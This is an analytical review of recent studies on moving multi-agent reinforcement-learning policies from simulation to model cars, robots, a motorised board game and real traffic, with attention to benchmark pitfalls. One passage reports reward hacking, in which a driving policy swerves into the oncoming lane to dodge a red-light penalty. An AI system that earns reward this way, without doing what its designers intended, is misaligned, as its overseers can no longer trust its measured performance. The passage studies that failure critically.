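### Model cars

The Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab is a miniature road network for model cars at one-eighteenth scale, with an eight-lane intersection, a highway loop and ramps between them. Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, trained three driving policies that differed only in seed. They then ran the policies without further training in three settings:

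1. The training simulator, where a car instantly does what the policy commands.
2. A digital twin, which is a more detailed simulation with imperfect sensors and a vehicle model fitted to recordings of the real cars.
3. The model cars themselves, which an overhead camera locates.

Each setting had 27 runs of 18 seconds with three cars. All three policies came from one method, so the experiment tests whether that method's policies still work after the move but does not compare methods.

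| Setting | Collisions between cars per 100 m | Distance outside the lane per 100 m | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | 0.37 | 46.0 m | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 | 38.8 m | 0.77 m/s |
| Model cars | 4.49 | 41.1 m | 0.73 m/s |

The collision rate on the model cars was 12 times the rate in the training simulator. Three cars cover about 40 metres in a run, so the rates correspond to roughly 4 collisions in the training simulator, 24 in the digital twin and 48 on the model cars. A few bad runs account for much of the model-car figure. Excluding the highest and lowest quarters of runs, the rate is 2.45 on the model cars and 1.47 in the digital twin.

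Beerwerth and colleagues identify two causes of the changes, one of which is the control system. In the training simulator, the policy's speed and steering commands go straight to the car. In the other two settings, software turns the commands into a planned path, and a separate controller steers the car along it. This controller smooths out jerky steering, which is why the cars kept to their lanes better outside the training simulator. Someone who measured only lane keeping would have concluded that the policies drove better on real hardware.

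The other cause is physical realism, including sensor noise, slow motors and communication delays. The digital twin and the model cars share a control system, so the rise from 2.10 to 4.49 collisions reflects physical effects that the twin doesn't fully capture. The earlier rise, from 0.37 to 2.10, is harder to explain because the control system, the vehicle model and the sensors all changed at once.

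The policies did not drive especially well to begin with. They had trained only at the intersection, and on the full map they drove nearly half the distance outside their lanes, even in their own simulator. In early trials with five model cars, collisions were so frequent that the researchers used three instead.

### A motorised board game

In the tabletop game KLASK, two players hold magnets under a board to move strikers on top of it, and each tries to knock a ball into the other's goal. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a version in which motors move the magnets. They trained a policy in simulation by self-play against its own earlier versions, without the small magnetic obstacles of the commercial game.

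The first policies failed immediately on the real machine because they had trained with idealised motors. A real striker moving at 0.5 metres per second takes 77 milliseconds to stop and another 111 to reach the same speed in the opposite direction. The policy makes 50 decisions a second, so a reversal lasts about nine decisions. A policy trained with a striker that reverses almost instantly will keep sending commands that the real motors can't carry out.

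Ramachandran and colleagues had tried to prevent such failures with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical settings during training. But the settings they list are friction and the ball's weight and bounce. None of these makes a motor respond late, so the policies could train across the full range of these settings without learning to allow for delay.

The successful approach was to learn a model of the motors. The researchers recorded how the real motors responded to a variety of commands, then trained a small network to predict the striker's next velocity from the last ten time steps, a fifth of a second, which is just long enough to cover a reversal. Policies trained with this network in place of the idealised motors worked on the real machine without further training, even without domain randomisation.

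The baseline policy then won one of ten games against a recreational player. With so few games, its true win rate against that player could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The policy often moved the striker in the right direction but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres. These misses make its strategy hard to judge, because a policy that can't hit the ball reliably can lose even with good tactics.

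Two students later retrained the baseline separately and got policies that played at a comparable level, although the paper gives no scores for them. The researchers also compared three reward schemes by Elo rating, but only in simulation, so the experiments don't show whether that ranking would hold on the machine.

### Four methods on shared robots

The Robotarium is a laboratory of small wheeled robots that researchers can use remotely for free. Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JaxRobotarium*, used it to compare four training methods on eight team tasks, in simulation and on the robots. For each method and task, they trained five policies with different seeds, picked the best one and ran it five times on the robots. The resulting 160 runs of 32 policies are enough for a rough check of rankings as well as individual policies.

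The rankings from simulation mostly held on the robots. In five of the eight tasks, no two methods with different average rewards in simulation swapped places. The biggest change was in Predator-Prey, where robots work together to tag a more agile robot that follows fixed rules. The table shows the average number of tags per run.

| Method | Simulation | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 5.2 | 3.8 |
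| PQN | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| MAPPO | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| QMIX | 0.4 | 3.6 |

QMIX ranked last in simulation but second on the robots, and the rank correlation between the simulated and robot results was 0.4. Jain and colleagues explain that a small difference in the robots' positions can make the prey flee in another direction, which changes the rest of the chase. A simulator can therefore reproduce one robot's movements accurately and still not reproduce how several robots behave when they react to each other.

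Chance could also explain the swap between QMIX and PQN. With five runs each, the standard error on the robots was 1.65 tags for QMIX and 0.54 for PQN. In a repeat with 15 runs each, PQN again led in simulation (3.0 to 0.3) and QMIX on the robots (2.6 to 1.6), but the gap on the robots was still within the margin of error. With random noise added to the actions during training, PQN led both in simulation (6.7 to 1.7) and on the robots (4.7 to 1.8).

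The robot experiments compared four selected policies, and the ranking of those policies may not match the ranking of the methods that produced them. In a warehouse task, QMIX came third in simulation when Jain and colleagues averaged over all five seeds, but its best policy earned the highest reward of the four both in simulation and on the robots.

These tests also couldn't reveal collisions, the most obvious failure with the model cars. A safety program changes any command that would make two robots collide, so no collisions occurred in the 160 runs.

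### Gigaflow and the Tartu policies

Researchers usually test driving policies in simulators before testing them on real roads. CARLA simulates traffic in invented towns. Waymax and nuPlan start from recordings of real traffic. In their simulations, the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow simple rules, such as keeping a gap to the car in front.

Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trains a driving policy entirely by self-play. It varies the rewards between simulated drivers, so that some are careful and others reckless. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, cite its result of more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents in traffic made up of its own copies. They based two policies of their own on Gigaflow's approach, aiming eventually to drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. One policy used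 a Deep Sets neural network and the other a Transformer, and both trained on a detailed map of the city.

The table compares the policies on three sets of CARLA routes and on Waymax. All scores are out of 100.

| Policy | CARLA Leaderboard | LAV | Longest6 | Waymax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | 93 | 99 | 92 | 99.2 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 29 | 17 | 23 | 96.4 |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 30 | 27 | 18 | 93.6 |

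Both Tartu policies scored far below Gigaflow on CARLA. This is weak evidence against Gigaflow's approach, because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and each trained on a single graphics processor. Gigaflow had also trained on maps derived from CARLA, while the Tartu policies had not trained on CARLA's roads at all.

Which Tartu policy scores higher depends on the benchmark. The Transformer policy did better on Longest6 and Waymax, while the Deep Sets policy did clearly better on LAV. On the LAV routes, the Transformer policy completed 80% of the distance and the Deep Sets policy 52%, but the Transformer policy lost more points for breaking traffic rules.

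During training, Sisask and colleagues randomly made each car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than the policy had commanded, without giving the policy this information. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Here, unlike in the board game, randomisation varied what differed in the new setting.

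### Traffic lights, stop signs and right of way

Sisask and colleagues then watched recordings of 110 cases in which the Transformer policy broke CARLA's red-light rule. They estimated that about 84% came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation. The training simulator penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalises a car that has already crossed the line but isn't fully inside the intersection when the light turns red.

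In the other 16%, the car swerved into the oncoming lane and drove around the stop line, which covers only the lanes that enter the intersection, so it avoided the penalty. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the policy earns the reward without doing what the designers intended. The policy would have appeared to obey the lights if it had been tested only in its training simulator.

The stop-sign failures had a different cause. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish between stop signs and yield signs, and yield signs are far more common in the city, so the researchers didn't penalise cars for failing to stop. A simple count of the 117 violations in CARLA would hide how much they differed in severity. Of these, 62% happened when there was nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car yielded but stopped too early or too late. The remaining 14% were dangerous because the car didn't stop at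 all.

In a further experiment, Sisask and colleagues found a problem that collision counts would miss. They set up 63 encounters in which one car approached on a main road and another came from a side road with a stop line. The same policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of encounters, the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome of only one encounter.

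The copies coordinated well with each other, like two left-pressers in the button game, but they had evidently not learned the legal right of way. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, so a policy that relies on the human giving way could cause a crash.

### New cities and the other side of the road

The side of the road people drive on is also a convention, but a map can show it. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination in 42% of episodes. They then trained it further by self-play on Singapore's map, with a penalty for straying too far from the original human-like policy. After this training, it succeeded in 87% to 94% of episodes, depending on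 which version they selected.

Most of the improvement came from cars staying on the road. Failures in which a car left the road fell from 36.0% of episodes to 0.9%, while failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Self-play on Boston's map alone helped much less in Singapore, so the benefit came largely from practising on Singapore's roads. The policy controlled every moving vehicle in the main tests, so they tested it in an unfamiliar city but not with unfamiliar drivers.

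*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that its self-play policies drive correctly in left-hand traffic without human examples or explicit instruction. However, its maps include cities with left-hand traffic, and its simulator penalises driving against a lane's marked direction. A policy can therefore drive on the correct side by following the lane's direction. This skill is useful, but weaker than inferring an unfamiliar convention from other drivers' behaviour.

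### When the test traffic does not react

Self-play, in which a policy trains among copies of itself, should help most when other drivers react to what the policy does. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, compared four policies trained partly by self-play with one trained among replayed and rule-based vehicles. Across six nuPlan tests, the self-play policies averaged between 92.24 and 93.11 points, and the other policy averaged 93.01. The best self-play policy scored higher than the other policy in three tests and lower in three.

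The researchers attribute the lack of a consistent advantage to nuPlan's vehicles, which don't negotiate as human drivers do. This explanation is plausible but untested. The comparison also wasn't entirely even, because the self-play policies trained in a quarter as many simulated worlds at once, for twice as many updates.

nuPlan's score can also favour the wrong policy. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi researchers added a reward for obeying red lights. Violations fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores dropped, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points, because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations. Someone who chose between the two policies by score would have picked the one that ran more red lights.

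*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tries to make self-play more demanding. During training, half the cars earn extra reward for making their neighbours' networks less certain about what to do, while the other half just try to drive well. At test time, every car drives normally. The researchers trained policies with this method and four others on recorded Waymo traffic, using four seeds per method, then tested them on two other traffic datasets, nuPlan and Argoverse 2.

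The main result on nuPlan is a "score" of 99.12%, compared with 97.97% for ordinary self-play. The paper defines this score as the share of cases in which the car reaches its goal without a collision. But it also reports a collision rate of 9.53%, so the score could be at most 90.47%. The Waymo figures conflict in the same way, so the paper must have counted collisions differently in the two measures. Comparing the goal and collision rates separately is safer.

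| Recorded traffic | Goals reached, ordinary self-play | Goals reached, new method | Collisions, ordinary self-play | Collisions, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 99.64% | 99.72% | 1.92% | 2.25% |
| nuPlan | 98.27% | 99.24% | 9.61% | 9.53% |
| Argoverse 2 | 89.33% | 93.05% | 9.66% | 9.84% |

The new method reached more goals in unfamiliar traffic but was not noticeably safer. Collision rates on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 are high for every method, partly because the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and do not brake for a car that was not in the original recording.

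The study also ranks five methods by goals reached. The ranking was the same on Waymo and Argoverse 2, and only third and fourth place swapped on nuPlan. This is encouraging for using one collection of recordings to predict results on another. But all three tests ran in simulation. The policy controlled every car on Waymo, while on the other two datasets it could not influence the other vehicles as it would influence real drivers.

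### A policy in real traffic

Xiaomi's researchers have also used a policy to drive a small fleet of real vehicles, and a video shows it on a crowded city street. They trained it through self-play, although self-play had shown no clear advantage on nuPlan, because they expected copies of the policy to interact more naturally than rule-based vehicles. The training scenes came from their own driving records, with randomised conditions and some of the errors that a real car's perception system makes.

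*DriveZero* doesn't report the distance driven, the number of collisions or how often a person had to take over. The video shows that a policy trained by self-play can handle at least some dense traffic among human drivers. It can't show how often the policy fails, or whether a policy trained without self-play would have done worse on the same street. To show with 95% confidence that a policy has fewer than one accident per million kilometres, a fleet would need to drive about three million kilometres without an accident.
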